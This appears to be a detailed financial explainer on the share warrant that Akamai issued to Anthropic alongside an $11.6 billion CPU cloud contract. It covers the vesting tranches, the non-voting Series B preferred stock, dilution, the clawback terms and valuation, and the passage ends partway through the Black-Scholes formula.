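# Akamai's Share Warrant for Anthropic: Terms, Value and Consequences

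## The two companies and the contract behind the warrant

In September 2026 Akamai Technologies, an American company that sells content delivery, security and cloud computing, issued a warrant to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. A warrant is a right to buy shares from the company that issues them, at a fixed price, until a set date. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Can Build 5% Akamai Stake Through Cloud Spending* (2026), this one lasts seven years and covers preferred stock convertible into 7,741,020 Akamai common shares, about 5% of the company, at $111.33 per common share. Anthropic earns the first part of the warrant when it begins paying under an $11.6 billion contract for computing capacity, and the rest only if it commits to buy more.

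Akamai's warrant gave Anthropic a claim on Akamai's own shares, which Akamai had never before included in a cloud contract. Suppliers more commonly offer large customers a discount. The two companies' needs in 2026 partly explain the arrangement. Akamai's old business was declining, and its new one was growing from a small base. Anthropic didn't have enough machines to meet demand for its models.

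### Akamai

Akamai began in 1998 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as an attempt to deliver web pages without congestion. It built a content delivery network, in which servers around the world keep copies of a customer's pages, videos and software downloads. A reader in Jakarta can then fetch them from a nearby machine instead of the owner's server on another continent. The Next Web's *Akamai's stock had its best day in 22 years* puts the network at more than 4,000 locations in 130 countries, and reports that websites came to depend on it but delivery became a commodity whose price keeps falling. Under Tom Leighton, chief executive since 2013, Akamai expanded first into security and then into cloud computing, which means renting out processors, storage and networks. It entered the cloud business in 2022 by buying Linode, a company that rented virtual servers, for $900 million.

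The three businesses differ greatly in size. Akamai (2026) reported revenue of $1.1 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Security brought in $604 million, or 55% of the total, up 10% from a year earlier. Delivery and some older cloud applications brought in $396 million, down 6%. Cloud infrastructure services, the line to which the Anthropic contracts belong, brought in $99 million, only 9% of the total but up 39%. Quarterly cloud revenue rose by about $28 million over the year, which barely offset the decline of about $24 million in delivery. Most of the company's growth still came from security.

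### Anthropic as a buyer of computing

Anthropic needs computing capacity to train its models and to run them for customers, and it has bought that capacity from many suppliers. According to The Next Web, Claude already ran on Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's AI chips when Anthropic agreed to take all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. In June 2026 Anthropic signed a supply agreement for memory and storage with the chipmaker Micron. *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal* (Riley, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic took a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data centre company TeraWulf, which expects about $19 billion from the lease. In August, news emerged of a larger deal for AI computing power at a West Virginia campus run by the cloud company Nscale. KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion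 cloud deal with Anthropic*, a Reuters report, puts that deal at $45 billion.

Akamai is a mid-sized supplier compared with these. The Nscale commitment alone is nearly four times the size of the September contract. But $11.6 billion is more than two and a half times the revenue Akamai expects from all its customers in 2026.

### Why an AI developer buys ordinary processors

The September contract is for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in any laptop or server, whereas much of what Anthropic rents elsewhere is AI chips. Akamai described the need as "accelerating CPU workload demands", as quoted by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*.

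A language model produces text by multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is good at this because it carries out thousands of identical small calculations at once. A CPU does fewer things at a time but can handle nearly any task, such as following a long chain of varied instructions, opening a file, querying a database or serving a web page. Any online service needs CPUs for these tasks, and a chatbot that only answers questions needs a modest number of them.

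AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, need many more CPUs. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The model, running on AI chips, writes a first step, perhaps a command to search the code. A CPU executes that command, usually in an isolated environment where a mistake can do no damage, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next step. The CPU then edits the file, builds the program and runs its tests. This loop may repeat dozens of times before the bug is fixed. Thousands of agents working at once need thousands of these environments. Training adds to the load, because when a model learns to program by trial and error, its attempts have to be run and checked.

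Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer told Reuters that investment would keep expanding to support "increasingly compute-intensive agentic workloads". It is reasonable to infer that Anthropic wants the CPUs largely for agents, but Bourne was speaking about the whole industry, and Akamai's own phrase does not mention agents.

When the two companies made an earlier deal in May, The Next Web gave another reason for choosing Akamai: its many sites are close to users, so a model running there can answer with less delay. This argument applies only partly to the September contract. It concerns running models, and an agent that works on a task for twenty minutes gains little from a reply that arrives a few hundredths of a second sooner.

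### How a warrant works

Suppose a company gives a customer a warrant on 100 shares at $100 each, and the customer pays nothing for it.

- If the shares trade at $150, the customer can pay $10,000 for stock worth $15,000, a gain of $5,000.
- If they trade at $100, the customer would pay $10,000 for stock worth $10,000, and may as well wait.
- If they trade at $70, the customer does not buy, and has lost nothing.

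Using a warrant to buy the shares is called exercising it, and the fixed price is called the exercise price. It is $100 in this example and $111.33 for Anthropic's warrant. The holder gains if the share price rises and is not hurt if it falls.

Anthropic's warrant vests in four parts, each with its own condition. Anthropic can exercise each part only once it has vested.

The shares a warrant covers can also differ from the common stock that trades on the stock exchange and normally carries votes. Preferred stock is a separate class whose rights the company sets. It often has no vote, and it often ranks ahead of common stock for dividends or for what is left if the company is wound up. Akamai's warrant is for a new class of non-voting preferred stock called Series B, each share of which converts into 20 common shares. People therefore count Anthropic's possible stake "as-converted", as if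 the preferred stock had already become common stock.

Akamai's existing shareholders bear most of the cost of the warrant. When a holder exercises a warrant, the company issues new shares, which reduces every other shareholder's percentage of the company. This is called dilution. Akamai had 144 million common shares outstanding at the end of June 2026, so an investor with 1.44 million shares owned 1% of the company. If Anthropic earned, bought and converted everything the warrant covers, that investor's stake would fall to about 0.95%.

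Akamai has issued warrants before. In the second quarter of 2026, it received $657 million upfront from issuing warrants in connection with its convertible notes, which are bonds that can turn into shares. Anthropic's warrant was instead tied to a promise to buy computing.

### From the first cloud contracts to the warrant

The September contract was the fourth large cloud commitment that Akamai disclosed in 2026, and by far the largest.

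| Disclosed | Customer | Commitment | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | Unnamed US technology company | $200 million | 4 years | $50 million |
| May 7 | Anthropic, not named by Akamai | $1.8 billion | 7 years | $257 million |
| August 6 | Another unnamed US technology company | More than $600 million | 4 years | More than $150 million |
| September 24 | Anthropic | $11.6 billion | 7 years | $1.66 billion |

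The February customer wanted AI chips. In a press release the following month, Akamai (2026) described a cluster of several thousand Nvidia Blackwell processors in a single data centre, along with other services on its wider cloud.

In its first-quarter results, Akamai (2026) described Anthropic, the customer in the May contract, only as a "leading frontier model provider", a frontier model being one of the most capable AI models of its day. Bloomberg identified the customer a day later, citing people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that Akamai would not add to what it had disclosed. The May contract carried no warrant. Akamai expected the contract to start bringing in revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026, with $20 million to $25 million in that quarter. The Next Web wrote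 that the contract would more than double the cloud business's yearly revenue, which overstates the increase. Cloud revenue was then about $380 million a year, and another $257 million a year would raise it by roughly two-thirds.

In August Akamai announced the third contract, with a new customer that wanted computing to develop robots. It added that the cloud contracts it had signed since January, with "numerous customers", were together worth more than $2.8 billion. Kelly mistakenly attributes that whole total to Akamai's earlier deal with Anthropic, but Anthropic's share was the $1.8 billion from May.

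The warrant agreement between Akamai and Anthropic is dated September 18, 2026. Akamai disclosed the contract and the warrant on September 24, and its shares rose by more than 20% in after-hours trading. The warrant, at least, was signed on September 18, although Reuters gave September 24 as the day of signing.

### What Anthropic agreed to buy

Under the September contract, Anthropic commits to spend about $11.6 billion on cloud capacity and related services over seven years. Akamai is to supply the capacity, which is for CPU work, from its distributed cloud. That cloud includes data centres for rented computing, of which Akamai counted 41 in March, as well as the thousands of small sites that deliver web pages. Akamai expects to spend about $5.5 billion on equipment and other capital costs to serve the contract.

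Akamai's presentation to investors, as reported in Nordqvist (2026), *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal*, schedules first service for late 2027, a build-up through 2028, and then about $1.7 billion of revenue a year. Akamai therefore left its 2026 revenue forecast unchanged. At full rate, the contract would bring in more than four times what the entire cloud business was earning in mid-2026.

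The estimates fit a seven-year term that begins when service starts, which would carry the contract into the mid-2030s. Seven full years at $1.7 billion a year come to $11.9 billion, close to the $11.6 billion commitment after allowing for a slow start. If the term began in September 2026, service starting in late 2027 would leave fewer than six years to deliver the capacity, and the yearly rate would have to be about $2 billion.

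Anthropic's obligation to pay the $11.6 billion is conditional. The contract consists of a master agreement and several project plans for particular orders. Akamai has to deliver the capacity and keep it available. Anthropic may end a project plan after a serious outage, under specified conditions, according to Novaknown, which draws on Akamai's filing with the US securities regulator. The master agreement also allows termination for a material breach that isn't remedied.

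Anthropic may also commit up to $9 billion more, which would bring the contract's total to $20.6 billion, usually rounded to "about $20 billion". Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic* reports that each further purchase of $3 billion is subject to terms that both companies accept, although news reports tend to present the expansion as Anthropic's choice. Anthropic therefore has no right to demand the extra capacity at a price already fixed, and Akamai has no assurance that Anthropic will want it. The last three parts of the warrant, which cover about 3% of Akamai, depend on those later agreements.

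## What Anthropic may buy: the shares, the price and the missing votes

Most accounts of the deal count the warrant in common shares, but what Anthropic may actually buy is preferred stock, in much smaller numbers and at a much higher price per share. The warrant covers 387,051 shares of Series B preferred, each convertible into 20 common shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What the Next Billion Costs*, went through the warrant that Akamai filed with the US securities regulator and gives the exercise price as $2,226.60 per preferred share. (The newsletter discloses that it prepares its research with an Anthropic tool.) The familiar figures follow from these:

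- 387,051 preferred shares × 20 = 7,741,020 common shares
- $2,226.60 ÷ 20 = $111.33 per common share
- 387,051 × $2,226.60 = $861.8 million to exercise the whole warrant

The two ways of counting have caused confusion. The Reuters report that KSL carried describes Anthropic buying "Series B shares at $111.33 each", a price that is too low by a factor of 20. At that price the whole warrant would cost $43 million, or $5.57 for each common share, and Akamai would be selling a twentieth of the company for almost nothing. The real total of $861.8 million is about what Anthropic will pay Akamai for six months of computing once the September contract is running at its full rate.

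The number of common shares that each preferred share converts into may change. Novaknown describes the preferred as "initially convertible" into 7,741,020 common shares, and terms of this kind usually adjust for events such as stock splits. If Akamai split each common share into two, a Series B share would normally convert into 40 common shares instead of 20, so Anthropic would still get the same fraction of the company for the same money.

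### How the companies set the price

The exercise price is 20 times the volume-weighted average price of Akamai's common stock over the 30 trading days before the warrant's issue date. Volume weighting gives days of heavy trading more influence on the average. If one million shares trade at $100 on one day and three million at $120 the next, the simple average is $110, but the volume-weighted average is $115, because buyers paid $460 million for four million shares. Averaging over 30 days keeps a single good or bad day from setting a price that will last seven years.

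The 30 trading days before the issue date, September 18, began on August 6, the day Akamai disclosed its contract with the robotics customer. The average therefore includes investors' response to that contract but not to Anthropic's, which became public on September 24. The jump in Akamai's share price after that disclosure did not change Anthropic's price.

Cape Fear Advisors writes that "the strike equals the market". The strike, or exercise price, does equal the market price from before the public knew of the contract. There is a good case for using that price, because on September 18 the companies had no other market price, and basing it on later trading would have meant signing without knowing the terms. But the news that moved the shares was Anthropic's own order, and both companies could guess which way it would move them. Had they used the 30 trading days after the announcement, the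 first jump in the share price would have gone to Akamai's existing shareholders. Under the terms they chose, Anthropic shares in that jump if the share price holds up, but only on the part of the warrant that vests.

Anthropic's price of $111.33 a share was not unusually low for 2026, since it falls between the average prices Akamai paid for its own stock in the first two quarters. According to Akamai's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the regulator for the period to June, the company spent about $206 million in the first quarter buying back just under two million shares, or about $105 each. In the second quarter it bought three million more at an average of $134.54. Anthropic's price is 17% below that second-quarter average.

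### What "about 5%" is a percentage of

The warrant covers a fixed number of shares, so the percentage it represents depends on the share total used. The figures for June 2026 come from Akamai.

| Total used | Shares in the total | The warrant's 7,741,020 shares as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Common shares outstanding on June 30 | 143.6 million | 5.4% |
| The same, plus the warrant's own shares | 151.3 million | 5.1% |
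| Average diluted share count, second quarter | 153.7 million | 5.0% |
| The same, plus the warrant's own shares | 161.4 million | 4.8% |

The first row compares the new shares with the existing ones. This shows how much Akamai's share count would grow, but it overstates Anthropic's stake because the new shares would also be part of the total. Anthropic would own 5.1% of the enlarged company on an as-converted basis.

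Companies use the diluted count, in the third row, to calculate a cautious figure for earnings per share. It includes shares they may have to issue under existing promises, for example to employees paid partly in stock or to holders of convertible notes. These added about nine million shares to Akamai's second-quarter average. If those shares were also issued, Anthropic's stake would be 4.8%.

The number of shares had changed little by the autumn. dpa-AFX's *Akamai Technologies Inc Profit Drops In Q3* (2026) gives a third-quarter profit of $117.1 million, or $0.77 a share, which implies about 152 million shares, close to the diluted count for the spring. Akamai's "about 5%" is therefore a fair rounding whichever of these totals is used.

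The companies seem to have started from a percentage and worked back to the shares, since 387,051 is not a round number. The warrant's common shares are exactly 5% of 154,820,400, which is within about 1% of the diluted count for the second quarter. The companies may have taken 5% of a diluted count from shortly before the issue date. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but it would explain why the warrant's shares are more than 5% of the undiluted count of shares outstanding.

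Anthropic's percentage stake will also depend on how Akamai's share count changes over the warrant's seven years. Akamai had 150.0 million shares outstanding at the start of 2025 and 143.6 million in the middle of 2026, because it bought back more stock than it issued. If the count had fallen to 130 million by the time Anthropic exercised the whole warrant, the stake would be 5.6%. If note conversions and employee stock awards had raised it to 160 million, the stake would be 4.6%. Anthropic would pay $861.8 million in either case.

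### The rights of the Series B shares

Holders of the Series B shares receive dividends and liquidation proceeds as though their shares had already become common stock, according to Novaknown, which draws on Akamai's filing. By contrast, the preferred stock that start-up investors typically buy returns their purchase price before common shareholders receive anything.

If Akamai were wound up and had $50 left for each common share after paying its debts, a Series B share would receive 20 times that, or $1,000, although Anthropic would have paid $2,226.60 for it. Under the usual start-up terms, Anthropic would get its $2,226.60 back first, if there was enough money, and the common shareholders would divide the rest. Either way, lenders would be paid before any shareholder, and Akamai had about $7.6 billion of convertible notes on its balance sheet at the end of June.

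The right to dividends matters little for now. Akamai's cash flow statements for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 list no dividends. The company instead returned money to shareholders by buying back stock, spending $616 million in the first half of 2026. Buybacks would benefit Anthropic only indirectly, by making its fixed number of shares a larger part of the total. All of these rights come with the preferred shares, so Anthropic has none of them until it exercises the warrant and pays.

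The Series B shares would not let Anthropic vote on who sits on Akamai's board, on a merger or on executives' pay. Its one narrow protection would come from the law of Delaware, where Akamai is incorporated, which generally gives even non-voting shareholders a separate class vote on a charter amendment that would worsen the terms of their own shares. If Anthropic exercised the full warrant and kept the shares, it would hold about 5% of the claims on Akamai's profits and assets, and the other shareholders would still have all the votes in ordinary elections.

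Owners of convertible stock can often choose when to convert it, but Anthropic cannot. Novaknown explains that Anthropic can't convert the preferred shares into common stock while it or a wholly owned subsidiary holds them. If Anthropic transfers them to anyone else, they convert automatically, and the new owner receives ordinary Akamai shares with ordinary votes.

This rule makes the stock much easier to sell. Few investors would buy unlisted, non-voting preferred shares without a discount. Because the shares convert automatically, Anthropic can offer a buyer the same common stock that everyone else holds. The other shareholders keep their full voting power while Anthropic holds the shares and lose some of it when Anthropic sells.

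Anthropic might be able to gain votes by moving shares to a company it owns only in part. By Novaknown's description, a subsidiary in which Anthropic held 90% would count as an outsider because it is not wholly owned. Shares moved there would gain votes, which Anthropic would in practice control. The warrant's limits on transfers may well prevent this, since lawyers who draft such agreements usually look for loopholes like this one.

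### Limits on selling to competitors

The warrant restricts Anthropic's ability to sell the shares to competitors. The definition of a competitor is one of three passages that Akamai blacked out in the public copy, according to Cape Fear Advisors. US securities rules let a company withhold terms from a filed contract if they are not material to investors and the company treats them as confidential.

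The competitors are presumably Akamai's, since such clauses exist to keep a rival from obtaining a large block of a company's stock. How much the clause restricts Anthropic depends on the hidden definition of a competitor. A narrow definition might name a few firms that deliver web content or sell security services. A broad one might include every large cloud company, including Amazon and Google, which compete with Akamai and also supply Anthropic. In that case, some of the companies that know Anthropic best could not buy the block.

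The clause probably matters less for an ordinary sale on a stock exchange. The seller doesn't choose the buyer and usually never learns who it was, so a ban on particular buyers works mainly for negotiated sales of large blocks. The holding's size also suits a sale on the exchange, since the whole warrant covers about 7.7 million common shares, roughly two and a half times the number Akamai bought back in the second quarter of 2026.

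### Why the shares have no votes

Tom Leighton, Akamai's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the warrant "helps bring the companies together". That is a reason to give Anthropic equity, but it doesn't explain why the shares have no votes. Readers have to infer that from the warrant's terms, Akamai's share counts and US law.

Akamai's charter, which sets the kinds of stock the company may issue, partly explains why the two companies chose preferred stock once they had decided against votes. Akamai's balance sheet lists a single class of common stock, which votes, and the company would need shareholders to amend the charter to create a non-voting class. Preferred stock is simpler because a charter normally lets the board create a new series and set its terms without a shareholder vote.

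The charter also helps to explain why each preferred share stands for many common ones. It authorizes only 5,000,000 preferred shares, and Akamai has reserved 700,000 of those for a Series A, a type of stock that companies usually keep as a defence against hostile takeovers. Akamai has never issued any Series A shares, according to the balance sheet's count of shares outstanding, but the reservation leaves 4,300,000 preferred shares for other uses. At a ratio of one to one, Akamai would have needed 7,741,020 preferred shares, more than it had available. At 20 to one, it used 9% of the available shares. A ratio of two to one would also have fitted, so the limit doesn't explain why the companies chose 20.

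Akamai had authority to issue about 547 million more common shares, some 70 times the number the warrant covers, so it could have given Anthropic a warrant on voting common stock. The two sides chose shares without votes instead.

Disclosure rules may be one reason the warrant is for non-voting shares. In the United States, an investor that holds more than 5% of a listed company's voting stock must report the stake publicly. The rule also counts shares the investor has a right to acquire within 60 days, which would include the vested part of a warrant on common stock, and adds them to the company's total before calculating the percentage. On Akamai's August share count of 143.7 million, a fully vested warrant on common stock would have put Anthropic at 5.1%. The rule should not apply to the Series B shares, because they carry no vote and Anthropic cannot convert them.

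Staying under 5% is a weak reason for the whole design, even though the terms fit it closely. The first part of the warrant would bring Anthropic to only 2.1%, and the first three parts together to 4.1%. Anthropic would pass 5% only after committing the last of the $9 billion in further purchases. The companies could also have stayed under 5% by cutting the warrant by about 177,000 common shares, or 2.3%. Akamai had already disclosed the stake publicly, so staying under 5% would have concealed little.

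US merger law provides a stronger motive. A buyer of voting stock worth more than a set amount, a little over $130 million in 2026, must generally notify the antitrust authorities and wait, usually 30 days, before completing the purchase. This would have affected Anthropic much earlier than the disclosure rule, because the first part of the warrant alone costs $345 million to exercise. If the warrant had been for common stock, Anthropic would probably have needed clearance before exercising it, and perhaps again for later parts as its holding grew. The law exempts purchases of up to 10% made purely as an investment, but Anthropic might not want to rely on that because it is also one of Akamai's largest customers.

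Non-voting stock avoids the problem because the notification rules apply when a buyer acquires votes, so Anthropic could ordinarily exercise the entire warrant without a filing. The shares gain votes only when they pass to someone else, and that buyer would have to notify the authorities only if its own holding was large enough. The ban on voluntary conversion fits this explanation well, since Anthropic might have to notify the authorities if it could convert the shares itself and chose to do so.

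Akamai may also have wanted to keep a large customer from voting in its elections. Anthropic would gain as a shareholder if Akamai charged more for computing, but it would have to pay those higher prices as a customer. Its spending under the September contract is so much larger than its possible stake that it would usually prefer lower prices. Five percent of the votes would rarely decide a board election, but it could matter in a close one, and directors who had to negotiate prices with Anthropic might prefer not to need its support. Akamai's other cloud customers, some of which may compete with Anthropic, could also object to Anthropic having a say in how their supplier is run.

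The terms fit this motive and the merger rules equally well. Both concern votes held by Anthropic, and neither gives Akamai a reason to withhold votes from a later buyer.

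## How Anthropic earns the warrant and how it can lose it

The warrant has four tranches. The first, 40% of the total, depends on a payment, and the other three, 20% each, depend on further orders. Akamai can take a tranche back if Anthropic fails to pay for the computing tied to that tranche.

The table follows the schedule that Cape Fear Advisors found in the filed warrant. The last column uses Akamai's June 2026 share count and includes the new shares in the total.

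| Event | Anthropic's total commitment | Common shares vested so far | Part of the warrant | Stake in Akamai, as-converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $11.6 billion | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| First payment under Project Plan 3 | $11.6 billion | 3,096,408 | 40% | 2.1% |
| $3 billion more committed | $14.6 billion | 4,644,612 | 60% | 3.1% |
| $6 billion more committed | $17.6 billion | 6,192,816 | 80% | 4.1% |
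| $9 billion more committed | $20.6 billion | 7,741,020 | 100% | 5.1% |

### The first payment

Akamai and Anthropic signed two project plans on September 18, which together make up the $11.6 billion. The first tranche of the warrant vests when Anthropic first pays under one of them, which Novaknown identifies as Project Plan 3. Signing alone did not earn Anthropic the tranche, though Riley's statement that it should vest "in connection with today's commitment" could easily suggest otherwise.

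The payment condition protects Akamai's shareholders. If Akamai never delivered the capacity, Anthropic would have nothing to pay for, and Akamai would not have given up stock for a contract that brought in no money. Once service begins, though, the condition is easy to meet, because any first payment appears to be enough. At the full rate, a month of computing will cost Anthropic about $138 million, or 1.2% of its commitment. The first bill will probably be much smaller, since Akamai plans to add capacity gradually through 2028. Anthropic could therefore earn 40% of the warrant after paying less than 1% of its commitment.

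The first tranche had probably not vested by November 2026. Lincoln (2026) reports in *What Akamai Technologies (AKAM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that Akamai had contracted for all the data centre space and power it needed for Anthropic, and had secured about 70% of the hardware, memory and other components. Akamai did not expect to start service until late 2027. If Anthropic pays only for capacity it receives, the tranche will vest around then or a little later.

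A deposit would bring that date forward. Akamai had some reason to want one, because it planned to spend about $1.7 billion in the last quarter of 2026 on components for the contract. But it told investors it would fund its expansion mainly from existing cash and operating cash flow, which does not suggest it was counting on a large advance from Anthropic. Anthropic may well start paying under the May contract before that date, but those payments do not count towards the warrant.

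### The three later tranches

Each of the later tranches covers 1,548,204 common shares. Anthropic earns them when its additional contractual value, meaning what it has committed to buy beyond the two project plans, reaches $3 billion, $6 billion and $9 billion. The rate is the same for each:

1,548,204 shares ÷ 3 = 516,068 shares per extra $1 billion

That is one share for every $1,938 Anthropic commits. The September contract's tranche is 3,096,408 shares for $11.6 billion, or about 267,000 shares per $1 billion. Akamai thus offered nearly twice as much stock per dollar for future orders as for the September contract.

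Anthropic earns the shares in steps, however. An extra $2.9 billion earns it nothing, and an extra $5.9 billion earns it no more than $3 billion does. In negotiating a $2.8 billion order, Anthropic would therefore have a reason to make it slightly larger or longer.

The warrant's thresholds are cumulative, so ten orders of $300 million should earn a tranche, even though Akamai's announcement refers to "each additional $3 billion purchase", which sounds like a single order. Smaller orders are more likely for now. Ed McGowan, Akamai's chief financial officer, said in November that the company planned to have capacity for deals of several hundred million dollars, and that its forecasts and plans included no further multibillion-dollar ones. Akamai assumes in its revenue outlook for 2028 that Anthropic orders none of the extra $9 billion. Anthropic has until the warrant expires in September 2033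 to reach the thresholds.

Only commitments count towards these thresholds, not usage. If Anthropic bought extra computing month by month, without promising to continue, it could spend more than $3 billion extra without earning a share. If it signed a five-year order for $3 billion, the tranche would vest at once, before Anthropic had used or paid for any of the new capacity. Novaknown's headline that Anthropic is building its stake "through cloud spending" obscures this difference.

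A price rise under the existing contract would probably not count either. McGowan said that the September contract allows the price to be adjusted to protect Akamai's margins if components it has not yet ordered become more expensive. Anthropic might then pay more than $11.6 billion for the same capacity. But the extra money would fall under the two project plans already signed, and the thresholds measure commitments beyond them.

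The companies have yet to agree on a price for the extra capacity. As Cape Fear Advisors points out, the warrant fixes how many shares Anthropic earns per dollar it spends, but not how much computing a dollar buys. This gives Akamai a way to recover some of the warrant's cost. Suppose the two companies could reasonably price a block of processors at either $2.7 billion or $3 billion. Anthropic would earn no shares at the lower price but a tranche at the higher one, so it might agree to pay the extra $300 million in return for the equity.

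### If Anthropic pays too little

If Anthropic pays less than it owes under any of its contracts with Akamai, section 2.04 of the warrant treats this as a "Payment Shortfall", and Akamai may claw back the tranches Anthropic earned through that contract. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this section is missing from the summary in Akamai's current report, the regulatory filing that announced the deal.

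Akamai can do this before or after Anthropic exercises the tranche. If Anthropic has already exercised it, Anthropic loses the shares themselves rather than just the right to buy them, and Akamai pays nothing for them. Anthropic would apparently not get back the exercise price either, which is about $345 million for the first tranche and $172 million for each of the others. It therefore risks more by exercising early than by waiting.

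The clawback also covers common stock into which the preferred shares have already converted. This would be hard to apply because the preferred shares convert only when Anthropic transfers them, so another investor already owns any common stock Akamai could take back. American commercial law generally protects a buyer who pays for shares without knowing of anyone else's claim to them, and Akamai could hardly pursue thousands of people who bought on the stock exchange. A buyer who negotiated directly with Anthropic for a large block would have weaker protection, since Akamai has published the warrant and a careful buyer would have read it. The clause would be workable if it required Anthropic to hand over an equal number of shares, which Anthropic would first have to buy.

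Before Akamai can use the clawback, it must give Anthropic written notice and then a set time, called a cure period, to pay what it owes. Akamai blacked out the length of that period in the public copy. If it were ten days, the clawback would be a serious threat whenever a bill went unpaid. The threat would be much weaker if it were six months, because Anthropic could pay very late and still keep its shares.

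The other defence is to dispute the bill. If Anthropic contests a shortfall in good faith, Akamai cannot complete the clawback until the dispute is over. Anthropic might argue, for example, that it owes less than Akamai charged because a fifth of the processors were out of service for a month. This protection is sensible because Akamai could otherwise threaten to take back shares to win an ordinary argument about an invoice. It also lets Anthropic delay a clawback, but only through an honest dispute.

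No further part of the warrant can vest while a shortfall continues. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a dispute suspends only the clawback, so a contested bill may still delay the next tranche. Anthropic would then have a reason to settle the dispute quickly if it was about to place a large order.

Anthropic's shares could remain at risk after the warrant expires. If service begins in late 2027 and continues for seven years, Anthropic will still be paying under the September contract in 2034, but it must exercise the warrant by September 2033. It would therefore have to pay for the first tranche of shares before it had finished paying for the computing they depend on.

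### If a contract ends early

Anthropic also loses any unvested part of the warrant if an agreement ends before Anthropic has reached the relevant threshold. This happens automatically, without notice or a cure period. For example, if the agreement ended after Anthropic had made its first payment and committed an extra $3 billion, it would lose the remaining 40%, or 3,096,408 shares.

Anthropic can end the September contract only for cause, such as a material outage or a material breach that Akamai has not fixed. Akamai could deliver late. It said in November that problems with supplies and other companies' data centres had delayed two of its cloud deals, moving about $30 million of revenue from the end of 2026 into 2027. McGowan said the companies had resolved the problems and the delays would not trigger penalties. A similar delay to the September contract would at least postpone Anthropic's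 first payment, and therefore the first tranche. A long enough delay might let Anthropic end the contract.

If Anthropic ended a plan because of an outage, it would probably keep whatever had already vested. Akamai can claw back a tranche only if Anthropic has failed to make a payment that was due, and after a justified termination the later payments would normally not fall due. If a serious outage in 2029 led Anthropic to end both project plans after paying $2 billion, about a sixth of its commitment, it could keep all of the first tranche. Akamai would lose the customer and still have to honour that part of the warrant.

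Neither Cape Fear Advisors nor Novaknown mentions an exception for a contract that ends through Akamai's fault, so Anthropic may lose the unvested tranches even then. That would give Anthropic a small reason to put up with poor service, though it could earn those tranches only by ordering more from Akamai.

Cape Fear Advisors argues that Akamai gave Anthropic equity in return for a long promise, and that the clawback enforces the promise. It compares the September contract with Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX, which is worth about $1.25 billion a month, nine times as much per year as the September contract. Either side may end the SpaceX arrangement after the first three months, and it gives Anthropic no equity in SpaceX. The comparison shows that a large order alone does not earn a customer equity. But the May contract between Akamai and Anthropic also lasts seven years and carried no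 warrant, so the length of the promise cannot be the whole explanation either. The September contract is both long and very large by Akamai's standards.

### An example of a shortfall

Suppose by January 2029 Anthropic has paid all its bills under the September contract and the first tranche has vested. It then signs a further order for $3 billion over five years, or $50 million a month, which earns it the second tranche of 1,548,204 shares. In 2030 it exercises that tranche, pays Akamai $172 million, and keeps the preferred shares.

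If Anthropic runs short of money in 2031 and pays only $35 million a month on the new order for six months, it will owe Akamai $90 million. If it signs another $3 billion order during those months, the third tranche will not vest while the shortfall lasts.

Akamai sends written notice, which starts the cure period. If Anthropic pays the $90 million within that period, it keeps its shares. If it argues in good faith that Akamai delivered too little capacity, it keeps them at least until the dispute ends. If it does neither, Akamai may cancel all the shares in the second tranche, even though Anthropic has paid most of what it owed on the new order. The first tranche should be safe, because the shortfall relates only to the new order.

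Anthropic would do much better to pay a $90 million debt than to leave it unpaid. At a share price of $130, it would lose stock worth $201 million and presumably still owe the $90 million, since losing the shares would not settle the debt.

The threat is weaker if Anthropic has not exercised the tranche. It would lose the chance to gain about $29 million immediately if Akamai's shares were at $130, but at $100 it would lose only the chance of the price rising above the $111.33 exercise price before the warrant expired. A collapse in demand for AI could push Akamai's share price below the exercise price and leave Anthropic unable to pay its bills. Akamai would then gain little from cancelling the warrant and would have to rely on its ordinary right to sue for the money.

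## What the warrant is worth and how it is booked

In early November, seven weeks after Akamai issued the warrant, its shares had fallen to $83.09 (Kearing, 2026, *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Q4 2026 Earnings Guidance*), well below the exercise price of $111.33. Anthropic had no reason to exercise the warrant at that price, but it still had considerable value because the shares have until September 2033 to recover.

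### The value of exercising at once

If Anthropic exercised a vested part of the warrant and sold the shares the same day, it would gain:

(share price − $111.33) × vested common shares

If the share price is below $111.33, the value is zero.

| Akamai share price | Gain per common share | First tranche (3,096,408 shares) | Whole warrant (7,741,020 shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.09 (early November 2026) | None | $0 | $0 |
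| $100 | None | $0 | $0 |
| $150 | $38.67 | $120 million | $299 million |
| $200 | $88.67 | $275 million | $686 million |

Analysts disagree about which row is most realistic. Susquehanna cut its price target for Akamai from $140 to $90 after the November results, according to Kearing, and at $90 the warrant would still be worth nothing on exercise. 4investors' *Akamai Aktie* (2026) reports that HSBC upgraded the shares to "buy" on December 4 with a target of $163. At that price, Anthropic would gain $400 million by exercising a fully vested warrant.

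### The value of waiting

An investor can value a right to buy shares without predicting the share price. Suppose a share costs $100 now and will be worth either $150 or $70 in a year, and that borrowing is free. A right to buy the share at $100 will then be worth either $50 or nothing.

The investor can get the same result without the right. He buys 0.625 of a share for $62.50, using $43.75 of borrowed money and $18.75 of his own. If the share rises to $150, his holding is worth $93.75, which leaves $50 after he repays the loan. If it falls to $70, his holding is worth $43.75, which is just enough to repay the loan. The right must therefore be worth $18.75. At any other price, traders could make a guaranteed profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the more expensive one.

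In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula that applies this reasoning to a share whose price moves continuously:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r + σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

The symbols have these meanings:

- C is the value of the right to buy one share.
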